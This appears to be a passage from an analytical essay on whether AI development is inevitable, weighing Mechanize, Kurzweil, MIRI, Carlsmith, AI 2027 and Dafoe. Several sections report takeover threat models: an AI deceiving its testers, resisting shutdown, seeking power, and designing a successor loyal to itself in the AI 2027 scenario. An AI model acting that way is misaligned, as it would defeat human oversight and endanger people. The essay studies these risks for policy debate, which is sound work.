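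This reply weakens their conclusion, because if a generation without cloning doesn't count against the claim, a generation without full automation wouldn't either. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, and deny only that people can forgo it altogether. A legislator could agree with them and still vote for a moratorium that lasts longer than the life of any current legislator.

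Barnett and colleagues think limits on AI will fail because a country that rejected AI would quickly fall far behind the rest of the world. That gives each country a reason not to reject AI alone, but it doesn't apply if the leading countries act together. Barnett and colleagues don't discuss an agreement among those countries. They also treat humanity's present ability to coordinate as fixed, although people invented the institutions that make and enforce agreements, and could improve them.

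Barnett and colleagues use room cleaning to argue that full automation offers an overwhelming advantage. A person using a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots that need no person could clean a thousand rooms at once. They extend this reasoning to virtually every job. The economic argument is plausible if the robots are good and cheap enough, but it shows only what companies would gain if governments let them automate. A law requiring a person in the room would remove the advantage in any country that enforced it.

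### What is left without the autonomy claim

Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, answered the essay point by point. In *Technocalvinism*, he compares the essay's outlook to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved and who damned. He thinks the belief appeals to people in the industry because it frees them from blame for what they build.

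Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented independently. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas' backs instead of hitching the llamas to carts. So a society can know about a useful technique and not adopt it. A defender of Barnett and colleagues could answer that such societies eventually lose out to rivals that adopt it, but that argument relies on competition, not on the supposed tendency of inventions to appear on schedule.

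Drago also notices that the claim narrows as the essay goes on. At first, the claim is that technologies in general emerge "almost spontaneously" once the conditions are right. Later, it is that only technologies with overwhelming advantages are unstoppable. The narrower version is more believable, but Drago thinks nothing could refute it, because its defenders can say of any technology people did without that its advantage was too small. He is right unless someone specifies in advance how large the advantage must be and how long a refusal must last to count against the claim. Barnett and colleagues specify neither, though people could at least try to answer their question about substitutes beforehand.

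Drago's main example of steering is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, but governments and investors supported alternatives until they could compete on price. This is differential technological development, and Drago hopes for something similar in AI, where systems that help people do their jobs would improve quickly enough to compete with systems that replace them. He thinks these assistants have an advantage because more individuals will want them than companies will want automation, so their makers can learn faster from customers. He admits he can't guarantee this will work. His case also relied partly on AI agents being weak in 2025, and they have since become much more capable.

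Drago also argues from AI's own history. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have earned it more. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return. Drago concludes that people's choices brought AI forward by decades. If he is right, other choices could have delayed it by decades. Barnett and colleagues can accept this, however, since they claim that AI was bound to arrive eventually, not that it had to arrive now.

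If the essay dropped its autonomy claim and granted that the leading countries could jointly prevent full automation, it could still forecast that they would probably choose not to. The profits are enormous, military rivals distrust one another, and governments have often failed to keep powerful technologies in check. These reasons could support a high probability that someone will automate the economy, but not the essay's statement that the "only real choice" is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to begin it, because people could also work for a joint refusal.

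### Why hasten the inevitable?

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this self-defeating, since anyone who truly thinks an outcome is inevitable has no need to work for it. He cites Marx and Calvin as similar cases. Marx considered revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and Calvin preached to people whose fate he thought God had already settled.

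But there is no contradiction if the outcome is fixed and only its timing is open. A couple who are sure their house will sell eventually may still pay an agent to sell it by spring. Barnett and colleagues can take the same view of automation, because they already accept that people can delay it.

However, inevitability is then no reason to hurry. An outcome can be inevitable and still be better later than sooner, as most people think death is. To justify hurrying, Barnett and colleagues have to show that sooner is better, by comparing what people gain from an earlier arrival with what they lose by having less time to prepare.

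We can see how much depends on this with some invented numbers. Suppose an optimist thinks full automation has a 90% chance of going well, and measures success in years of the better life it would bring. If automation arrives a year earlier, the expected gain is 0.9 of those years. But there is also one less year of preparation, which would have raised the chance of success by δ. If success would last T years, the expected loss is δ × T.

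- If T is 50, roughly the remaining lifetime of a young adult, hurrying is worthwhile as long as δ is below 0.9/50, or 1.8 percentage points.
- If T is 1,000, because later generations count as well, hurrying is worthwhile only if δ is below 0.09 percentage points.

Two people who agree on every question about the technology could therefore disagree about how fast to develop AI simply because one cares more about the distant future. Barnett and colleagues estimate neither quantity.

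Mechanize's engineers can take credit for earlier cures only if they automate the economy sooner than others would have without them, and in that case they share responsibility for whatever harm the haste causes. Keller makes this point in *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to the essay, saying that people who speed AI up shouldn't pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity". Speeding up leaves society less time to adapt and plan, and Keller thinks it increases every risk of the transition.

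Keller adds that how an outcome comes about can matter even when the outcome itself is fixed. In Keller's view, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, whereas independence in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Keller isn't calling for a halt to AI, expects decent odds of a good future, and doesn't want the United States to stop alone. Keller also counts the deaths of children during a delay among its harms.

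### The same determinism with a worse ending

Barnett and colleagues spend two paragraphs on whether full automation is desirable. They expect vast material abundance and cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, and they think people might even eliminate chronic pain. They conclude that the benefits will probably far outweigh the downsides, but they don't say what the downsides are.

Keller is a self-described "technodeterminist" and is worried about AI for that reason. Keller thinks that how a society produces its goods largely predicts what the society is like. Growing rice requires shared irrigation, for example, while wheat suits family farms. Rulers of countries with abundant natural resources tend to concentrate on controlling those resources and treat the inhabitants less well. By the same reasoning, a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason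 to look after them. Keller accepts a moderate form of the impact claim, and it points towards a bad outcome.

Barnett has published a similar worry. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The reasoning is that companies can't multiply land or energy as quickly as artificial workers. As workers become plentiful while land and energy stay scarce, each extra worker adds less to output, so wages fall. They could fall to the cost of running an artificial worker, which may be less than a person needs to live on.

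Barnett did not conclude that people would starve. Drago reports that Mechanize has since argued that people could live on investments, charity and government payments, and has noted that rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. Drago replies that those countries still have strong incentives to care about ordinary people, and that in most states that depend on oil revenue, the rulers profit while the population suffers. Either way, the last step of the Mechanize argument depends on a forecast about taxes and welfare, which the essay doesn't provide.

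### Kurzweil's law and Modis's larger curve

Ray Kurzweil bases his confidence on long-run trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) observes that any one technique improves in an S-curve, slowly at first, then very quickly, then hardly at all. As a technique nears its limit, engineers move to another, as they did in computing when they went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Added together, the S-curves make an exponential. Kurzweil thinks the growth rate is itself increasing. By his figures, the computing speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

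He offers a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. So, for some constant k,

dW/dt = kW

and knowledge grows exponentially. Kurzweil then adds total spending on computation, N, which gives

dW/dt = kNW

If N is itself growing exponentially, W grows faster than any ordinary exponential.

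Human decisions enter the equations through the term N. Companies and governments choose how much to spend on computing, and if they spent nothing, N would be zero and W would stop growing. The equations are therefore compatible with a decision to stop. Kurzweil thinks nobody will make that decision because every small improvement in machine intelligence is worth money. His own speech-recognition company couldn't even give away versions that were two generations old. To stop the progression, he writes, "we would have to repeal capitalism" and all economic competition with it. His forecast is about an economic system and would fail if that system ended, which he clearly considers out of reach.

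The Long Now Foundation (2005), summarising Kurzweil's case, noted that the dot-com boom and bust didn't show up on his curve of American e-commerce revenue. This is some evidence that such trends can survive a financial shock, but poor evidence that they could survive a deliberate attempt to end them, because the investors who pulled out of internet companies weren't trying to stop online shopping.

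Kurzweil also allowed that people could refuse some technologies. He supported what he called "fine grained" relinquishment, such as an agreement among nanotechnologists not to develop machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He opposed giving up whole fields, which he thought would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He also wrote that the story of the twenty-first century "has not yet been written", almost the reverse of Mechanize's title. Without the autonomy claim, his argument becomes a prediction that competitive economies will keep paying for better machines. That is reasonable, but an exponential curve can't show that governments couldn't interrupt the trend.

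Theodore Modis, who collected some of the data Kurzweil used, objects to the curve itself. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes natural growth with the logistic function:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so someone with only early data can easily mistake one for the other. When growth has reached 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is still only about 15% higher. Modis takes this point as roughly where the difference becomes clear, and by then only about a sevenfold increase remains.

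Even if new S-curves keep replacing old ones, as Kurzweil replies, growth can still level off, because a series of small S-curves can fit inside a larger one. Modis gives the example of the stable chemical elements, which scientists discovered in four phases over three centuries. The discoveries followed an S-curve within each phase and also over the whole period.

According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. That is fair, and it makes the shape of the curve less important than it seems. In 2001 Kurzweil thought that computation wouldn't approach its physical limits during this century. A ceiling that distant could leave plenty of room for superintelligence, but so might one seven times the present level, since nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence needs.

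Modis's record is mixed. Twenty years after his original forecasts, he reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 (earlier ones include the transistor and the internet), and that none had appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. But identifying milestones takes judgement, and a future historian might well count the language models of the early 2020s as one. In 2012 Modis also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow at most eightfold before levelling off, a limit chipmakers passed years ago.

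Political decisions matter no more in Modis's curves than in Kurzweil's, and even less in his examples. He argues that American society kept annual road deaths near 24 per 100,000 people for decades, and that if Ralph Nader hadn't campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s, someone else would have. He attributes the fall in deaths after 1980 to people travelling by other means, especially aeroplanes, and so gives no credit to safety laws. He compares the environmentalists who slowed nuclear power to "puppets" of deeper forces.

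### Optimists who need less

Accelerationists have a good reason to avoid the autonomy claim, since they are fighting people who might slow AI down. In his manifesto, which Fortune (2023) describes as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism, Marc Andreessen treats regulators as able to block progress. He also complains that the Precautionary Principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe, "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire" (quoted in Pérez-Urbina, 2025, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*). This is further evidence that he rejects the autonomy claim.

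The manifesto's most notorious line is weaker evidence. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reports Andreessen's view that impeding AI is "a form of murder". If AI will save lives, delaying it causes deaths even if its arrival is certain. Barnett and colleagues could therefore make the same accusation without giving up their determinism.

VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto* summarises Andreessen's version of the impact claim as the view that technological progress, powered by free markets, will invariably make society better. This makes the benefits conditional on free markets, and governments decide how free markets are. The manifesto therefore doesn't need the autonomy claim, because it argues about what would happen if governments left builders alone. To conclude unconditionally that abundance is probable, Andreessen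 would also have to show that governments will probably do so.

Pérez-Urbina's study analyzes, sentence by sentence, 14 texts that seven AI executives and investors, including Andreessen, published between 2017 and 2025. Ten of the texts combine visions of a near-utopian future with descriptions of technology as the engine of progress, and Pérez-Urbina reads this combination as a claim of inevitability. But any statement that technology is the "essential, primary, or inevitable" driver of progress counts as describing it as the engine. A statement that vaccines are the main reason fewer children die would qualify, even though it doesn't imply that anyone was bound to invent vaccines. The ten texts may therefore include several whose writers never said that progress was inevitable.

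Pérez-Urbina puts one of the 14, Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), in a milder category called "Benign Techno-Optimism". Texts in this category express great hopes for AI, but they contradict the idea that technology inevitably drives progress and propose remedies that aren't technical. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, comes close to the impact claim about medicine, where he expects AI to compress many decades of progress into a few years. He rejects the claim about politics because he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy and peace as he expects it to favour health, and he believes that democracies will have to work for that result.

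But Amodei also writes in the essay that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, unless the risks derail everything, because powerful market forces drive them. Market forces are a reason to expect people to build AI, so they can support a forecast of what people will choose just as well as they can support the autonomy claim. In 2026 Amodei proposed laws to slow the technology down, which suggests that he thinks governments can influence it. The essay would lose little without the word "inevitable", since most of it is about what AI could do if things go right.

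Sam Altman's essays contain both fixed and conditional claims about the future. In a 2021 essay, he calls the changes that AI will bring "unstoppable", but warns that most people will end up worse off if public policy doesn't adapt, and proposes taxing companies and land to spread the gains. In "The Intelligence Age" (2024), he writes that "we can have shared prosperity" on a scale that is unimaginable today. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that "can" expresses only a possibility, but thinks that Altman's confident tone makes the prosperity sound inevitable or highly likely. Altman does state a condition in the same essay, though it is a convenient one for the head of a company that needs chips and energy. Without enough of both, he says, AI will be a scarce resource that people fight wars over and that mostly serves the rich.

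Only one of the two parts of Altman's 2021 argument depends on the autonomy claim. According to Fisher and Severini, he is confident that the changes are coming because he thinks technological progress follows an exponential curve. As with Kurzweil, that doesn't show that governments couldn't interrupt this progress, so Altman would need evidence about what governments and companies are likely to do. His warning about public policy doesn't need such evidence, because it concerns what would happen if the changes came.

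## Catastrophe arguments, and the choices they leave open

The best-known argument for AI catastrophe is also conditional. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They add that "its creation can yet be prevented", and hope the book will rally enough decision-makers to prevent it.

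Some readers overlook the condition. A reviewer for Reason, in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines and that the machines will "inevitably" kill everyone. They do believe roughly the second claim, at least about machines built with today's methods. But they reject the first, which is the autonomy claim. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on their book's website, they write that "humanity absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress". Every American state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam, for example, and Yudkowsky and Soares think regulators hold back medicines, housing and nuclear power far too much. They say the obstacle to stopping superintelligence is that people don't understand the threat.

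MIRI's *The Problem* describes what the worldwide halt it proposes would require. To build the "off switch", governments would need to identify the developers, track the specialised chips, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who can order a shutdown. A ban by the United States and a few allies would not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares have published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. They would let people keep today's chatbots, self-driving cars and supervised medical AI. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet, but that governments should build the means anyway to have the option. The physicist Anthony Aguirre made a similar proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), whose chapters include "How to not build AGI" and "The choice before us".

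### A limited time to stop

Yudkowsky and Soares do hold something that resembles the autonomy claim, but it applies only from some future date. On the book's website they explain that they want to ban research as well as control chips because more breakthroughs "might make it effectively impossible" to stop people from making superintelligence. According to a 2026 essay in Persuasion, building superintelligence today would take an industrial effort so large that inspectors could find it. But as algorithms improve and chips get smaller, within a few years it might take too little equipment for anyone to monitor, and terrorist groups could then attempt it too. The autonomy claim could therefore become true in ten years even if it is false now.

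Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect monitoring to work forever either. They say humanity will need some other way out, and suggest that making people smarter could help them solve the technical problem. Their view is close to that of Mechanize's founders, who also expect delay at most but concluded that people might as well hurry. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the world has gone eighty years since the atomic bomb without a large-scale nuclear war, and they think another eighty years before superintelligence might well be enough.

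### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a more cautious version of the catastrophe argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given those above |
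|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such AI | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, say over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% |
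| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The premise about feasibility is partly a technical forecast. Carlsmith drew on a model that extrapolates from the human brain and trends in machine learning, and on a forecasting site whose users gave a 54% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040. But those trends continue only while people pay for them, which Carlsmith allows for. He expects humans to be able to create agents that rival or exceed them "if we so choose", unless a catastrophe, a deliberate choice or something else disrupts science first.

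Carlsmith's premise about incentives concerns what people will want. He gives several reasons they might not much want planning agents: translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to need one, specialised systems may be cheaper, and the danger might deter developers. But planning is useful for many jobs, and building a planner may be the easiest way to get a capable system. Carlsmith weighs these considerations and gives the premise a probability of 80%, an exercise that would be pointless for someone who believed the autonomy claim.

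People also don't always act on their incentives. Carlsmith's forecast that people will deploy dangerous systems comes later, in the premise about deployed systems seeking power. He supports it by discussing competition, the number of developers, and systems that deceive the people testing them.

If governments made dangerous systems so unprofitable that the 80% fell to 20%, and the other figures stayed the same, the total would fall from about 5% to 1.3%. People's choices also matter after deployment. The 40% chance that harm grows into permanent loss of power leaves a 60% chance that it doesn't, for instance because people heed early warnings and correct the problem.

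If we grant Carlsmith's first two premises, that the systems are feasible and the incentives strong, his probabilities for the remaining four multiply to about 10%. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. MIRI's figure is for superintelligence and Carlsmith's includes weaker systems, but most of the gap comes from what the two expect the technology to do once people have it.

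### A scenario that forks

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, has a decision as its turning point. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In October 2027 the public learns that its newest system, Agent-4, appears to be working against its makers. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only months behind.

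The scenario has two endings from that point. In the race ending, the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and goes back to systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a handful of people end up with enormous power.

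The same company with the same technology and the same rival gets two opposite results, so the scenario contains no strong impact claim. But one could accuse it of leaving out the choice of whether to build superintelligence, since somebody builds it in both endings and the committee chooses only how. One could accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of leaving out the choice of how to build it, since they think nearly everything depends on whether anyone does and the builder's conduct hardly matters.

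The scenario is presented as a forecast, with neither ending recommended. A revised model published in late 2025 put the full automation of coding a few years later. These dates have no bearing on whether anyone could stop. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a later plan that is relevant to that question, which Larsen (presumably Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario) presented in July 2026. All the major powers would make a deal, and the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Larsen calls the present course a "really scary status quo". The plan still ends in superintelligence, but it gives governments far more to decide than a single committee vote.

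### When people in the field did assume it

Cremer and Kemp's complaint that researchers had written off stopping was fair when they made it. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, said much the same a year later from inside the field. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), she reports that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed slowing it down. They had been willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good godlike machine, but thought it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of people. Grace's strongest view was that people shouldn't judge the two projects by such different standards of ambition.

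She also attacked the idea behind the dismissal, that technology is "a kind of inevitable path" for the world. For decades, she writes, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, although the infection killed half a million people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses.

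Regulators decided to hold the vaccines back, whereas nobody chose to delay penicillin, so its history shows only that an invention can develop slowly despite its enormous benefits. In neither case did the whole world give something up, but Grace was arguing for slowing AI, so she needed only to show that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. She suspected her colleagues of treating every force as either zero or infinite, and so of reasoning that if people couldn't stall AI for ever, they might as well not stall it at all.

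Grace tentatively suggested several measures, most of them mundane. Researchers could decline to work on dangerous systems, funders could move money to safer projects, and laboratories could agree on when to pause. She pointed out that many people can make the same choice without a world government. For example, almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody can see that it's a bad idea. The comparison works only if people can also see that building superintelligence is a bad idea, and Grace admitted that the people building it may be committed to the opposite view.

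In the years that followed, slowing AI down became a much more common aim in the field. In October 2025 the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, and they didn't have to accept MIRI's view of what superintelligence would do. The accompanying text also mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security, and calls extinction only a potential risk. A campaign for a ban therefore doesn't need a strong impact claim, although MIRI's own campaign relies on one.

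### "Whoever builds it"

MIRI holds that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone "whether it's built by a private company or by a military", in a democracy or a dictatorship. This is about as strong as an impact claim gets, but it covers only superintelligence built in a particular way by people who understand it as little as people do now. MIRI thinks AI could in principle be built without the present defects, and wants to wait until someone finds out how.

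On this view, who builds an AI system matters little because good intentions don't give a developer more control. Engineers write the training procedure and supply the data, but they don't write the system that results, and they can't determine its goals by inspecting it. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, Soares compares this to breeding animals, where you can know all about the pens and still not know what animal you'll get. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour while people are watching. MIRI compares training to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who like sugar and fat and who later invented junk food.

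The next step is that most goals are dangerous in a very capable system. A chess program takes your pieces without hating you, because taking them helps it win. Similarly, an AI with almost any long-term goal would do better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off or change the goal. MIRI then argues that people would lose a conflict with such an AI. It asks us to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than humans, getting through about two hundred years of thinking every week.

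If all this is right, everyone would die even under a careful government, just a little later than under a reckless one. But critics have found points where people's decisions could still change the result.

One of these choices is how to design AI. Carlsmith considers the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. He replies that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of how they make AI and might get most of what they want from systems that don't plan. MIRI answers that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so a superintelligence could hardly avoid pursuing goals. It also says that companies are trying to build goal-directed systems because customers want them. The first point supports the impact claim, but the second is a forecast of what companies will choose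 to build, and a law could make it false.

Bateman asks why institutions such as the police and intelligence services couldn't deal with an escaped AI as they deal with a cartel. Soares concedes that people might recover from some early losses of control, but thinks that past a certain level of ability there is "no coming back". He also recalls that, years ago, people assured MIRI that nobody would ever connect a dangerous AI to the internet and that trained gatekeepers would check everything it produced. Companies instead put their AIs online as soon as they could.

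That story is a good reason to doubt that companies will be careful, but it counts against the claim that the outcome would be the same "whoever builds it", because if carelessness is part of the explanation, a more careful builder would have better odds. Similarly, MIRI expects that a crash programme to solve the technical problem would fail, partly because too few experts can recognise a bad plan and too many people have reasons to lie about their own. It calls this "an organizational and bureaucratic problem". Both arguments therefore rest partly on claims about present-day organisations, not only on claims about the technology.

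*The Stories We Govern By* objects that people can learn from small failures first, and this is the hardest objection to settle. Soares answers that they get only one shot. People can test their methods only on AIs that couldn't take over if they tried, and those AIs are in a different position from ones that could. MIRI compares this to giving a candidate power in a board game, while they know you're watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler contrasts this single chance with a spacecraft crash, after which people can try again in a few years for some hundreds of millions of dollars.

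This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that good behaviour in tests proves a system safe. But it doesn't show that people would learn nothing useful as systems become more capable, and how much they could learn depends on how suddenly systems become dangerous. Soares says he doesn't know where the critical thresholds are, or whether there are any for machines. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* argues that the strict chip controls Yudkowsky and Soares want follow from very specific beliefs about how the danger will come, and that slightly different stories of AI takeover call for different research and policies. In one such story, people gradually lose power as they hand over more decisions, and there may be no single moment of failure. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but wishes the book had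 defended its later assumptions.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* also questions how much intelligence can do. It suggests that wars and elections may be too complex for anyone to predict and control fully, however intelligent, which would make chess a poor model for them. But MIRI's argument doesn't require full control. A modern army can't predict a battle perfectly either, and it would still beat an army from 1800. The objection does make a clean and instant victory for AI less likely, which would give people more time to notice and respond.

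I think these objections remove the certainty of catastrophe but leave a serious conditional risk. MIRI itself has recently used milder words, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building superhuman AI with present methods in a blog notice from May (MIRI, 2026). That would be true whether the probability were 60% or 99%.

### From the conditional to a forecast of doom

The removal test here is to grant that governments could stop superintelligence. That doesn't affect the claim in the book's title, which is only about what would happen if someone built it. It doesn't affect MIRI's figure of 90% either, because that figure assumes that governments don't act. People who quote it as MIRI's overall probability of doom leave out that assumption.

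To get an overall probability, we need the chance *h* that governments impose an effective halt, and the risk *r* that remains if they do:

P(extinction) = (1 − *h*) × 0.9 + *h* × *r*

If *r* is 0.1, the overall risk is 0.86 when *h* is 0.05 and 0.5 when *h* is 0.5. A reader could therefore accept everything MIRI believes about the technology and still think that humanity has an even chance of avoiding catastrophe. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is close to certain must also think that *h* is close to zero, which no fact about neural networks can establish.

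Yudkowsky has made that kind of forecast. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) quotes a post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that it was obvious by then that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, "or even try very hard". This was an extremely gloomy view of what people would choose, but three years later he was campaigning for a treaty.

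Soares bases his own expectations on similar evidence. He thinks superintelligence will come eventually if companies keep racing towards it with hundreds of billions of dollars and many of the best researchers. He sees little support in Washington for a halt, which he attributes to politicians having seen only chatbots. Some heads of AI companies say that someone else will build it if they don't, but he suggests that many of them would privately prefer everyone to stop. "I'm not here saying we're going to die," he told Bateman, and he cited the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals as proof that countries can act together.

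The impact claim and the forecast also affect each other. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no leader who understood the danger would want to race, since the winner dies too. They think that people who expect some country to cheat are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. So the stronger the impact claim, and the more widely leaders believe it, the higher *h* should be. If the true odds are nearer to Carlsmith's, or if leaders merely think they are, leaders will again be tempted to race, and inspectors and penalties will again be needed.

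## The view that competition forces adoption

Leaders can end up in a race that none of them wants to run. Allan Dafoe has built a general theory of technology, military-economic adaptationism, around this problem. In the short run and on a small scale, people can do what they like with a new technology. But if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the groups that refuse it lose customers, land or wars until they adopt it too or disappear. This is soft determinism, because any group can still refuse the technology but loses more and more by doing so.

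Dafoe explained the theory in 2025 to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He was by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which is competing to build advanced AI, but he had developed the theory as a doctoral student in the early 2010s. He described several levels of selection. Two friends can build whatever they want in a garage, but if they want it to spread everywhere, they have to compete for money. A whole way of life also needs land and defence, and a neighbour will eventually test its defences. Dafoe put the natural environment at the top level, because a society that wins its wars and dominates its markets can still exhaust the land it lives on.

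Dafoe thinks these levels explain why scholars disagree so much about determinism. Those who study an invention up close find people arguing and making decisions, while those who compare centuries find trends that hardly anyone seems to have chosen. He compares the close-up scholars to scientists who know that wind and falling stones make waves, and who laugh at a colleague for claiming that the Moon moves the sea. The colleague has noticed a real pattern but can't explain it. Dafoe offers competition as the missing explanation for the long-run trends in technology.

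### Who pushes people through the door

Historians often answer determinists by comparing technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, credits the image to the medievalist Lynn White, who argued in 1962 that the stirrup made heavily armoured cavalry possible in eighth-century Europe but did not oblige any ruler to build an army around it. Roland adds that people also decide whether to open the door, since somebody has to invent the technology first. Dafoe replies to White that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

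Some of Roland's own history supports Dafoe. When war chariots appeared in the Levant in the eighteenth century BCE, states from Egypt to Mesopotamia either adopted them or stopped competing in interstate wars. But Roland concludes that chariots were not as irresistible as they looked, because they lost their dominance within about a century of the battle of Kadesh in 1275 BCE, where the two sides fielded an estimated 5,000 of them.

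But one explanation for the chariot's decline is that foot soldiers with iron weapons learned to beat chariots. If so, competition led states both to adopt chariots and to abandon them. Another explanation is that the arms race in chariots and horses bankrupted the states that took part. That would also fit Dafoe's theory, though it would show that competition can push everyone into something that leaves them all worse off.

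Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Japan kept to this policy for roughly 200 years. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and handed over white flags so that the Japanese could ask him to stop firing. He promised to come back with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea had given Japan time, and that a state on the Asian steppe could never have waited so long.

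The case is good evidence that a refusal can last for centuries and that a stronger power can then end it, but weaker evidence that competition is independent of human choice. Dafoe himself says that Japan's refusal lasted only as long as the West chose not to force a change. The arrival of Perry's ships must have seemed beyond human control to the Japanese, but sending them was a US policy decision that a different president might not have made.

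The theory is also hard to test. Wars are rare, so competition mostly works through what people expect. Governments reform before anyone defeats them, just as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aeroplanes. But a historian could attribute the same reforms to an ideology of national greatness, and Dafoe admits this difficulty. Wiblin asked him whether Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really designs its cities with an invasion in mind. Dafoe answered that military competition has declined a lot, but that warnings about falling behind an adversary still have great force in domestic politics. Such warnings can persuade people even when they are false, so a politician's appeal to competition is poor evidence that the pressure is real.

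### A simple model of adoption

Some arithmetic helps to show how long a refusal can last. Suppose that a fraction x of all firms or states use a technology. The odds of adoption are x/(1 − x), and because adopters do better than the rest, these odds grow by a factor of (1 + s) each year. Here s measures the competitive advantage. It doesn't matter whether the holdouts convert or go out of business. After t years,

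odds = starting odds × (1 + s)^t

If 1% have adopted at the start, the odds are 1 to 99, and adopters make up half of the total when (1 + s)^t = 99. So

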